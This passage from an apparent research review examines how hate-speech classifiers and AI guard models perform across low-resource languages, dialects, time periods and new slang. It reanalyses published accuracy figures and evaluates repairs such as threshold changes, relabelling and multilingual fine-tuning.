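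In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Abigail Oppong and colleagues measured the overlap with English directly. They calculated how far harmful and harmless prompts differed along the English direction, as a share of the difference in English. The share was below 10% in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili for every model, except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%.

These small shares could be consistent with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues reported. If harmful and harmless prompts were ten standard deviations apart in English, a tenth of that distance would still give an AUC of about 0.76. But some shares were negative, such as −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in all their low-resource languages. They used different prompts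 and a direction based on ten languages instead of one, so the disagreement may come from the method, and neither result establishes a general fact about how models represent harm.

The evidence on refusal is also mixed. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) led to the view that models represent refusal in much the same way in any language in which they behave safely. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language in that work, and adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In the one model she studied, the representation carried over broadly between languages where the model behaved safely at least some of the time, but not reliably from languages where its safety training had largely failed.

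None of this research on activations explains why some models are least safe in English. It uses open models of modest size, but most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested are closed, so outsiders can't inspect their activations. Llama 3.3 would be a good model to study, because its weights are public and it was less safe in English than in translation.

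## Testing on new slang and later data

A classifier's training examples stop at some date, but people go on finding new subjects to argue about, coining words and giving old words new meanings. To find out how accurate a classifier will be on this new language, a developer has to test it on messages written after its training examples. Most published accuracy figures come from tests that don't separate the training and test messages by date.

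### Random and chronological splits

Developers usually shuffle a collection of labelled messages, train a classifier on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. Suppose a new insult appears in 50 messages, all from the last month of a two-year collection. About 40 of them will land in the training set, so the classifier can learn the insult before the test. In a chronological split, developers train on everything before a certain date and test on everything after it. If that date falls before the last month, all 50 messages are in the test set and the insult is missing from the training data, just as new slang will be when the classifier is in use.

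*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) was motivated by Contro l'odio, a website that maps hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. The site had trained its classifier on tweets from 2017 and was applying it to tweets from October 2018 onwards. The team tested two kinds of classifier on a separate sample of tweets for each month: a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between two classes of text, and AlBERTo, a version of BERT trained on Italian tweets.

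*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) reports that Florio and colleagues trained two classifiers, AlBERTo and a support vector machine, on 4,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017. Over six months of test data, AlBERTo's F1 fell by 0.227 and the support vector machine's by 0.284. Florio and colleagues found that AlBERTo was very sensitive to the time between its training tweets and the test. They calculated F1 only for the hateful label, though, so it would also fall if hateful tweets became rarer over those months.

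Justen and colleagues measured how much testing on a random split overstates a classifier's performance on later data. They used 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Staff read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.6%, and these decisions served as the labels. The researchers discarded accepted comments at random until the two labels were equally common overall.

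They then trained two classifiers on the same number of comments, varying only the age of the comments. One was trained only on comments from the first year. The other was trained on comments drawn at random from the whole period, about a third of which came from the last eight months. Both were tested on the same set of comments from those eight months, none of which were in either training set.

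| Test month | F1, trained on the whole period | F1, trained on the first year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

Over all eight months, the classifier trained on the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, and the one trained on the first year had an F1 of 0.590. A developer who used a random split would therefore have overestimated F1 by 0.042.

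The gap widened sharply in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic took over the news. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The classifiers used the frequencies of 3,000 common words and two-word phrases, so the older one had learned nothing useful about words missing from its training comments. Most of the new words named subjects, such as "Maskenpflicht" (a duty to wear a mask) and "Hamsterkauf" (panic buying), rather than being slang or insults. People can insult each other about masks in much the same words as about anything else, so the new topics should have reduced the classifier's performance less if it had learned to recognize insults on any subject.

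Old training data doesn't account for all of the decline. From November to June, F1 fell by 0.182 for the classifier trained on the first year and by 0.121 for the one trained on the whole period. The second classifier's data was mostly old too, which may explain part of its decline. The later comments may also have been harder to judge, or the newspaper's staff may have changed what they rejected. A chronological test that uses moderators' past decisions as labels can't distinguish a change in language from a change in the rules. Separating the two would require the same annotators to label comments from every period under one set of rules.

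In June, the classifier trained on the first year had precision and recall of about 0.60 but an F1 of only 0.473. A single label's F1 always lies between its precision and recall, so these figures are presumably averages over the two labels. An average F1 this far below both suggests that the classifier was overusing one label. Its recall had fallen only from 0.661 to 0.605, so much of the drop in F1 may come from a threshold that no longer suited the comments, and less from a lost ability to tell good comments from bad.

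### Forwards and backwards in time

Justen and colleagues also split their collection into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test block was later than the training block, but little or not at all when it was earlier. They suggest this is because later comments still use the vocabulary of earlier news stories, while earlier comments don't contain words that came into use later.

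The same asymmetry appears in language models in general. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models, each on web text from a single year, and measured how well they predicted text from other years. Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, where a lower loss means better prediction. The cost of training on the wrong year is

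$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The remaining loss was smallest when the training and test years were neighbours and grew steadily with the gap between them. It was larger for models tested on later text than for models tested on earlier text.

Classifiers can also do badly on text much older than their training data. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, includes a test of a hate speech classifier trained on a separate dataset. The classifier's F1, averaged over the two labels, was above 88% on tweets from 2020 to 2022, the years closest to its training data, but between the mid-50s and mid-60s on tweets from 2013 to 2015. Training on tweets from every year gave steadier results. A researcher who uses a current classifier to measure hate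 speech over the past ten years could therefore get a misleading trend.

Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering medical questions. The latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past years did. None of the tasks involved harm, but the same reasoning applies to a moderation test that pools messages from many years.

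A model's score can also change with the date of the test material for reasons unrelated to ageing. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on questions about later news articles but worse at predicting citations in later scientific papers. When a score falls over time, testers still have to find out what changed about the test.

### Twenty models on six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on about 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset collected in Singapore, and calculated F1 separately for each year. The models included small open ones, GPT-4o, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. For most of them, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period while F1 on harmless posts rose. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022.

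Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely too much on older associations and miss newer ones. Their example is "gammon", a kind of ham that became a political insult. But F1 also depends on how common hate is in each year's posts, and the published scores are enough to check this.

One small model, FLAN-T5-small, labelled every post "not hateful". For that label, its recall was 1 and its precision was simply the share of harmless posts, $h$. Its F1 on harmless posts was therefore

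$$F = \frac{2h}{1+h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{F}{2-F}.$$

This F1 score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022 even though the model labeled every post harmless, so the share of harmless posts must have risen from about 50% to about 71%.

With that share known, GPT-4o's F1 on each label is enough to work out its error rates. In 2017, it caught about 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless ones. If a classifier has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and a share $p$ of the posts is hateful, its F1 on hateful posts is

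$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p(1+r) + (1-p)f}.$$

Putting $r = 0.80$ and $f = 0.30$ into this formula for every year gives the score GPT-4o would have had if its error rates had never changed.

| Year | Share of posts that are harmless | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | F1 expected from its 2017 error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 62% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
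| 2020 | 68% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 71% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

About four-fifths of the fall occurred because hate was rarer in the later posts. GPT-4o still caught about 80% of hateful posts in 2022. The rest of the fall came from its false-positive rate, which had risen to about 36%. That rise could be chance, because there were only about 60 harmless posts from 2017, and a rate of 30% measured on 60 posts has a 95% Wilson interval from 20% to 43%.

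The same calculation shows that error rates barely changed in the main example in *Hatevolution*. Between 2017 and 2022, the F1 of mT0-large, an open multilingual model, fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. But the model caught about 48% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged 43% of harmless posts in 2017 and 44% in 2022, so it was hardly better than guessing in either year. Perspective was also steady, catching 35% of hateful posts in 2017 and about 34% in 2022, and wrongly flagging 7% and then about 8% of harmless ones.

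FLAN-T5-large got worse between 2017 and 2022. The share of hateful posts it caught fell from 78% to about 69%, and its false-positive rate rose from 40% to about 45%. There were so few posts from 2017 that these changes could be due to chance.

A simpler reason not to expect much decay here is that most of these models had training data covering the period when nearly all of the posts were written. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the last of the posts, and every other model with a known cutoff had data reaching at least September 2021. The experiment therefore tests models on language from different years, but rarely on language newer than their training data.

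The prompt may also have caused errors, because the models had to choose between "respectful" and "toxic", while the labels recorded whether a post was hateful. Some of GPT-4o's false positives are probably posts that are rude but not hateful.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then tested whether models that do well on fixed benchmarks also do well in the yearly test, by comparing the 20 models' rankings on HateCheck and three other benchmarks with their yearly ranking. All four rank correlations were slightly negative, from −0.15 to −0.28. With only 20 models, the 90% confidence intervals all include zero, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely. One classifier based on RoBERTa scored 0.95 on HateCheck but averaged only 0.59 in the yearly test. Time is only one possible reason for the gap. The yearly test also uses real posts instead of short written examples, and the posts come from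 a dataset about Singapore, which may differ from the benchmarks in dialect, subjects and standards of offence.

### Words the model has not seen

Replacing an old insult with a new word for it creates a meaning-preserving pair of messages. In their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues made pairs of this kind by replacing one word in each of 341 Reddit sentences with a neologism that had come into use between 2020 and 2023. The neologisms included new coinages such as "long covid", blends of existing words such as "doomscrolling", and old words with a new sense, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel car.

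Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the sentences. FLAN-T5-large changed the most, at 16.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 at 14.9%. GPT-4o changed 9.4% and Perspective 2.9%. Averaged over the two labels, Perspective's F1 on these sentences was 0.71, the highest of any model. GPT-4o's was 0.66.

The experiment didn't test swaps with familiar synonyms, so it can't show whether the models changed their labels because the words were new. Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models often change their verdict when someone paraphrases a text in ordinary words. If familiar synonyms changed the labels just as often as new words did, the flips would reflect general instability. The results by type of neologism don't point to novelty as the cause either. On average, models flipped on 6.4% of sentences with a new coinage, 6.5% with a blend and 5.3% with an old word in a new sense. The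 last group has only about 47 sentences, so one extra flip adds about two percentage points to a model's rate.

A classifier that labelled all 341 sentences harmless would get the same score as OpenAI's moderation service, which implies that only about 21 are hateful. GPT-4o changed its label on about 32 sentences, so at least about 11 of those were harmless. The test can show that new words change a classifier's labels, but it has too few hateful sentences to measure how often new words cause a classifier to miss hate.

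Another way to test a model's knowledge of new words is to ask it what they mean. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by people born since 2010, from gaming platforms, social media and video sites. They asked four models to explain each expression, describe how its meaning varies between platforms and identify any harmful uses. They put similar questions to 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. The table gives the percentage of answers that the researchers judged correct.

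| Group | Basic meaning | Variation with context | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11 to 14 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Professional moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adults, so the models' errors are poor evidence of shallow learning. A moderator who has never heard an expression can't recognise a harmful use of it either, however well they understand harm. The differences among the adults and the models are also small for a test of this size. A score of 38% on 100 expressions has a 95% Wilson interval from 29% to 48%.

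The children's lead is far too large to be chance, but the method favoured them. Focus groups of 24 children aged 11 to 14, possibly the same 24 who were tested, helped to establish what the expressions meant. Mehta, a member of this generation, and Giunchiglia then judged the models' answers against meanings that young users had confirmed. The children also saw screenshots and explained the expressions in their own words, while the parents filled in an online questionnaire.

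The bigger limit is that the models explained isolated expressions and did not moderate anything. "Let him cook" can be sincere encouragement for a player who is doing well or mockery of one who is about to lose, depending on the messages around it. How well a model explains the phrase alone may therefore not show whether it would read a full conversation correctly. Mehta and Giunchiglia also report that expressions common among young people from minorities had a false-positive rate 23% higher, but they describe no test in which a model decided whether to flag a post. They don't give exact versions of the models, so nobody can repeat the test on the same ones.

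The two kinds of question would be more useful together. If a classifier misses an abusive post, a tester can ask the same model what the unfamiliar word means. A wrong answer suggests that the model hadn't learned the word, while a correct answer means that it had learned the word but failed at a later step.

### Guessing an invented word from its context

People can often work out the meaning of a word they have never seen from the rest of the sentence. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. They wanted to help public health researchers find posts about opioids, so the models classified tweets by subject, not by whether they were harmful.

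The researchers chose eight slang terms that can refer to an opioid or to something ordinary, such as "blues", and collected ten tweets of each kind for every term, 160 in all. Then they replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon. Nobody uses these names for drugs, so no model could have learned the drug meaning from its training data. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to decide from the rest of each tweet whether it was about opioids.

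On the original tweets, the models were right 90% to 100% of the time. After the swap, they averaged 78% accuracy, 0.981 precision and 0.587 recall. In a typical run, a model would find about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and raise about one false alarm. A slang list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which had flagged nearly every original tweet, found only a tenth of the opioid tweets after the swap.

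This is good evidence that the models use context, because a system that recognised only familiar drug words would have done about as badly as the list. Nearly all of the models' errors were missed opioid tweets, although the researchers counted "unsure" answers as "not about opioids". A moderation system with the same balance of errors would miss some abuse in new slang but would rarely flag harmless posts just for unfamiliar words. toxic-bert and NSFW-T showed the opposite pattern on African American English, so this result suggests that unfamiliar wording does not have to raise a classifier's scores.

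How bad a recall of 0.587 is depends on how many clues the tweets contain without the slang term. Some of the 33 or so missed tweets may contain none, and a person would miss those too. Carpenter and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered tweets, so there is no human score to compare with the classifier's. A human score would be the most useful addition, for the same reason that Sabadin and colleagues compare classifiers with native speakers.

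The prompt specified opioids and told the models to reason step by step, which made the test easier than moderating for every kind of harm without being told which one to look for. Using Pokémon names may have made it harder, because the names already have a meaning and a model may have taken some tweets to be about the game. A made-up string of letters would not have that problem.

### Old words with new meanings

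A new meaning of a familiar word is harder to detect than a new word, which a classifier can at least flag as unknown. A classifier that has seen "gammon" ten thousand times in recipes will probably treat it as food even when someone uses it as an insult. In the notation used earlier, a new word changes $P(x)$ and a new meaning changes $P(y \mid x)$. The older meaning usually survives, so adding the word to a list of insults would only replace misses with false positives.

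Carpenter and colleagues tested words with two established meanings on real tweets. "Smack" can mean heroin, but of 5,895 tweets containing the word in a September 2022 sample, only 28 were about opioids. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.009, while the four models scored between 0.54 and 0.86. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and flagged five others that the human annotator had marked as unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but also flagged 25 unclear tweets and 20 that were plainly about something else. Those 20 were fewer than one in 200 of the clearly unrelated tweets.

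For "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, F1 was between 0.82 and 0.97. The models evidently don't treat either word as a drug term every time it appears. In another part of the study, the annotator labelled a tweet mentioning "actavis" as unrelated to drugs, but all four models labelled it as drug-related. The models were probably right, because Actavis is the name of a company that used to make a codeine cough syrup.

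These results concern meanings that were already in circulation when the developers trained the models. They show that the models can choose between two senses learned in training, but not how they would handle a sense that arose after their training data ended, which is the harder problem for a moderator.

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, built a list of English words for testing changes of this kind. It contains 19 words that kept a harmless sense and gained a derogatory one, including "snowflake", "karen", "ratchet" and "curry", with definitions of both senses. They have not yet tested a classifier on it.

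To find the words, the researchers started from 21,263 entries in nine lists of abusive language. They kept words for which Wiktionary, an online dictionary, records both an offensive and a neutral sense. Each word also had to occur at least four times in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and at least four times in a collection of about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then gave a small language model the definitions of each remaining word, without the word itself, and kept the 522 words whose definitions it classified as including both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning.

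Next, the researchers had two versions of Gemini 3 classify the 522 words in two roles, as a linguist of the early twentieth century and as a modern one. If a model called a word hateful in one role and harmless in the other, the word became a candidate. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates on average, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs of each model and kept the 23 words that both models had found. They then read examples of each word in use and removed four.

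The list is a reasonable starting point, but the models did not find every word on it unaided. The instructions for the historical role included two of the final 19 words, one of them "snowflake", as examples of words that were not offensive at the time. The newspaper archive is also a weak guide to when a word became an insult, because editors seldom printed abuse. "Swine", for example, is on the list but was an insult long before the internet. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the online posts, but these counts don't show how often it referred to a person.

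A tester could use such a list by writing a few short messages that contain each word. The table shows how three imaginary classifiers would handle some invented messages of this kind.

| Message | Knows only the old meaning | Treats the word as an insult everywhere | Uses the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A snowflake landed on my sleeve" | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| "Only a snowflake would cry about that" | No flag | Flag | Flag |
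| "Only a crybaby would cry about that" | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The first two messages form a contrast pair, which uses the same key word in two senses. The last two form a meaning-preserving pair, with a new insult and an older one. The last message also tests whether the classifier's rules cover this kind of insult. If the classifier doesn't flag "crybaby", its failure to flag "snowflake" isn't evidence of a gap in its vocabulary.

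Interpreting a failure requires comparing the age of the slang with the age of the classifier's training data. The derogatory senses on the list are all old enough to appear many times in the training data of a language model released in 2026. If such a model flags a mention of snow or misses the insult, it has failed despite having many examples to learn from. A toxicity scorer trained on comments from 2015 predates the common use of "karen" as an insult, so missing it would be more a reason to update the scorer than a sign that it never learned what an insult is. To test how a current model handles a meaning that is new to it, a tester needs words whose meanings changed after its training data ended. Dictionaries record such words late, so the tester will have to collect them from the people who use them.

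## Choosing a repair and checking that it works

Developers can change a classifier's threshold, hide dialect from it, correct its training labels, train it on more languages or give it definitions of new words. Each repair addresses a different cause of error, so whether it works is evidence of what was wrong with the original classifier.

### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold is the easiest repair because it needs no training. Suppose a classifier scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages in some dialect, and its developer then retrains it. The table gives invented error figures for both versions.

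| Threshold | Original: harmless flagged | Original: harmful missed | Retrained: harmless flagged | Retrained: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the original classifier flags 30 harmless messages. If speakers of the dialect complain, the operator can raise the threshold to 0.8, which cuts the false positives to 10 but doubles the number of missed harmful messages from 30 to 60. Raising the threshold doesn't change the messages' scores, so their ranking stays the same and the AUC stays at about 0.75. Retraining changes the ranking and raises the AUC to about 0.87. At a threshold of 0.8, the retrained classifier also flags 10 harmless messages, but it misses 30 harmful ones instead of 60.

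A developer who looked only at false positives would prefer the wrong repair. Raising the threshold reduces them from 30 to 10, while retraining and keeping the threshold at 0.6 reduces them only to 20.

The guard model Qwen3Guard labels a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, and this setting works much like a threshold. When Chu and colleagues counted it as unsafe in their Taiwanese test, F1 rose but the false-positive rate tripled, to 3.9%. Of the 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard then flagged, 18 were about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

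A separate threshold is a good repair if the classifier ranks messages well but scores one variety too high, as NSFW-T did with image prompts in African American English (AAE). The operator then has to know which variety each message is in. Software can easily recognise Thai, but it often can't tell whether a short English message is in AAE.

### Hiding dialect, changing labels and adding a specialist

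Most early work on AAE tried to reduce false positives in classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) hid dialect from the classifier. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) filtered the training tweets or changed their labels. Halevy and colleagues added a second classifier for AAE. The table shows false-positive rates on AAE tweets. The three groups used different labels and cutoffs for AAE, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

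| Repair | Training tweets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding dialect | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Hiding dialect | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Filtering | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Relabelling | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Specialist classifier | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Specialist classifier | Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% |

Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system work against each other. An encoder $H$ turns a tweet into a list of numbers, from which a classifier $C$ predicts the label $y$ and an adversary $D$ guesses the dialect. Training alternates between improving the adversary's guesses and adjusting the encoder and classifier to minimise

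$$\alpha\,L\big(C(H(x)),\,y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(D(H(x)),\,0.5\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The first term rewards correct labels. The second is smallest when the adversary can do no better than 50–50. The best results came with $\alpha$ at 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

If the encoder hid dialect completely, the classifier would have to flag the same share of tweets in both dialects. But Halevy and colleagues found that annotators gave a harmful label to 84% of the AAE tweets in the Founta dataset and 26% of the standard English ones. A classifier that flagged 26% of each would contradict the labels on at least 58% of the AAE tweets. Xia and colleagues encountered this conflict, as they could lower the adversary's accuracy by only about 2 to 10 percentage points before the classifier's accuracy collapsed. The original classifier had evidently relied on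 many of the same words that reveal dialect.

In the Davidson dataset, 97% of the AAE test tweets had a harmful label, which left only 49 on which the repair could show an improvement. The repair also failed on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, where the share called offensive rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%. Even the gain on the Founta tweets may come partly from more lenient classifiers, because Xia and colleagues chose the version of each classifier with the lowest false-positive rate and did not report how much harmful AAE it missed.

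Zhou and colleagues kept only the third of the Founta tweets that were hardest for a model to classify during training. They reasoned that easy tweets often contain a giveaway such as a swear word. Training on a random third barely changed the false-positive rate for AAE, so the gain from filtering came from which tweets they kept.

To relabel tweets, the researchers had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels (12%). Three of the researchers read 50 of the changed tweets and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. Relabelling reduced false positives more than any of their filtering or training methods did, which supports the view that bad labels caused part of the bias.

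A weakness of this method is that GPT-3 could soften a real insult when rewriting a tweet. It rewrote the n-word as "guy", for example, which removed the word most likely to trigger the classifier. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

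The gap in flagging rates between Black and white writers mostly remained. On 12,000 tweets from people who had reported their race, the original classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American writers and 7.2% of those by white writers, a ratio of 1.74. The ratio was 1.84 after filtering and 1.53 after relabelling. Training on a random third of the data, with no attempt to reduce bias, gave 1.60, so relabelling lowered the ratio little more than a random change in the training data might.

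Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a classifier rely less on swear words. They trained it alongside a simpler model that used only those words, so that the classifier would learn the patterns the simpler model missed. The false-positive rate on tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. None of their classifiers did well on a separate set of insults with hardly any swearing, so reducing the reliance on swear words was not enough to teach a classifier to recognise insults without them.

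Halevy and colleagues' specialist classifier starts from a BERT model trained further on unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it learns the dialect before it learns to classify. It checks only tweets that a general classifier has flagged and the dialect estimator has identified as AAE, so it can clear a flagged tweet but can't catch one that the general classifier missed. Adding it raised the share of harmful AAE tweets missed in the Founta data from 0.1% to 1.6%.

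Averaged over ten training runs, the false-positive rate fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, but the test contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the drop amounts to less than one tweet. Sorting messages by dialect can also let abuse through. On another test set, the estimator misclassified two tweets abusing Black people as AAE, and the specialist cleared both after the general classifier had correctly flagged them.

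### Training in a few languages to cover many

For most languages, developers can't collect thousands of labelled examples. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard model on 13 languages and tested it in others. The model has about half a billion parameters and builds on XLM-R, which had already learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages.

To choose the 13 languages, they translated harmful prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each. They grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters, then picked from each cluster one or two languages with plenty of data. The training data was 30,000 labelled English examples and their translations into the other 12 languages.

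The guard's average F1 on six safety tests was 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages absent from its safety training. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, the Hindi model scored 83.9, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. Labelled examples in the target language made little difference, so a lack of them may not be the main reason other guards fail in such languages. XLM-R already represented these languages similarly enough for the safety training to carry over.

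However, Bansal and Mishra report only F1, which can hide over-flagging. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two of the six tests, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. JBB-Behaviors, another of the six, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7. The guard scored 78.1 on it in English, 71.5 in Hausa and only 68.6 in Thai. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, it scored 69.8, compared with 61.5 for flagging everything. The transfer seems to work much better for recognising harmful requests than for telling them apart from harmless ones that resemble them.

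The tests in the 11 languages were machine-translated, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of examples annotated to reflect regional norms, the guard's F1 was only 56.8. Bansal and Mishra, who work for the AI security company Repello AI, acknowledge that this result shows the limits of relying on translation.

Translating the training data can create a new bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* at first translated only harmful prompts, so most of the guard's training examples in other languages were harmful. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. *HaloGuard 1.0* fixed this by translating each harmful prompt together with its harmless look-alike, covering 46 languages besides English. The table shows results for the smaller of the two released versions.

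| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The repair lowered the false-positive rate for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the languages in Arabic script to about the English level, so the guard no longer over-flags every non-Latin script. But it still flags about two-thirds of safe prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. A version with five times as many parameters still flags 60.7% in the Indic group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian group.

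A new threshold wouldn't be enough. If scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier for NSFW-T, the Indic error rates imply an AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.99 in English. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the two groups. Their figures don't fit this explanation, because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group had a smaller share of harmful examples and did far better.

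Their account of the translation process suggests that bad training text may be another cause. Some translation models answered a harmful prompt with a refusal in the target language instead of a translation. The filter searched for English phrases, so it missed a Swahili refusal, which entered the data labelled as harmless. More than 27% of one model's Yoruba output repeated the same words in a loop. Automatic checking was also unreliable in the lowest-resource languages. In an Amharic trial, a language model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers stopped using it for several African languages.

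### Training on local prompts

Azime and colleagues also used their prompts about local situations to train several models, including a guard with 270 million parameters based on a model already adapted to African languages. They describe the guard as competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is over 30 times larger. This is weak evidence that it works well, because ShieldGemma did little better than guessing on the African-language prompts, with an average F1 of 53.1%.

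In a second, more informative experiment, Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual chat model, on safe prompts paired with answers and unsafe prompts paired with refusals. Its F1 score for labeling new African-language prompts as safe or unsafe rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Adding explicit labels and harm categories to the training examples did not improve the score further (86.4%). The model could probably already process the languages fairly well but had too little training in applying safety rules to them.

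The test prompts came from scenarios that were not in the training data, so Tiny Aya Earth could not pass by remembering them. But Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts, so the model may have learned something about how Grok 3 words unsafe requests. The same training raised another small model's F1 on the English versions from 41.8% to 82.0% but made it worse at sorting prompts into categories of harm.

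Chu and colleagues built TWGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to Taiwan, by fine-tuning the model on 16,267 prompts from Taiwanese chatbot users and a popular discussion forum. On 665 other prompts from the same collection, 133 of them unsafe, TWGuard missed far fewer unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged far fewer safe ones than the original model.

| | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
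| Unsafe prompts missed | 58 of 133 | 8 of 133 |
| Safe prompts flagged | 14 of 532 | 1 of 532 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.654 | 0.970 |

Like AUC, the metric in the last row covers every possible threshold, but random guessing would score about 0.20 because a fifth of the prompts are unsafe. Changing the threshold could not have produced these improvements, so TWGuard must have learned something new about the prompts.

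It probably learned some local usage. One prompt that Llama Guard missed uses a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien expression for sex, spelled with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. About 69% of the missed prompts were gossip questions, a forum convention in which people phrase an insult or a hostile opinion as a casual question. One was about how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry.

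TWGuard may also have learned to recognize which source a prompt came from. Of the 669 unsafe prompts people wrote, 621 came from the forum. If the safe prompts came mostly from the chatbot, the gossip format alone would be a good clue that a prompt was unsafe, and TWGuard would wrongly flag innocent gossip. The safe prompts were also easy to classify, because Chu and colleagues chose ones that existing toxicity tools had scored low. A stronger test would use harmless and harmful questions from the forum in the same format.

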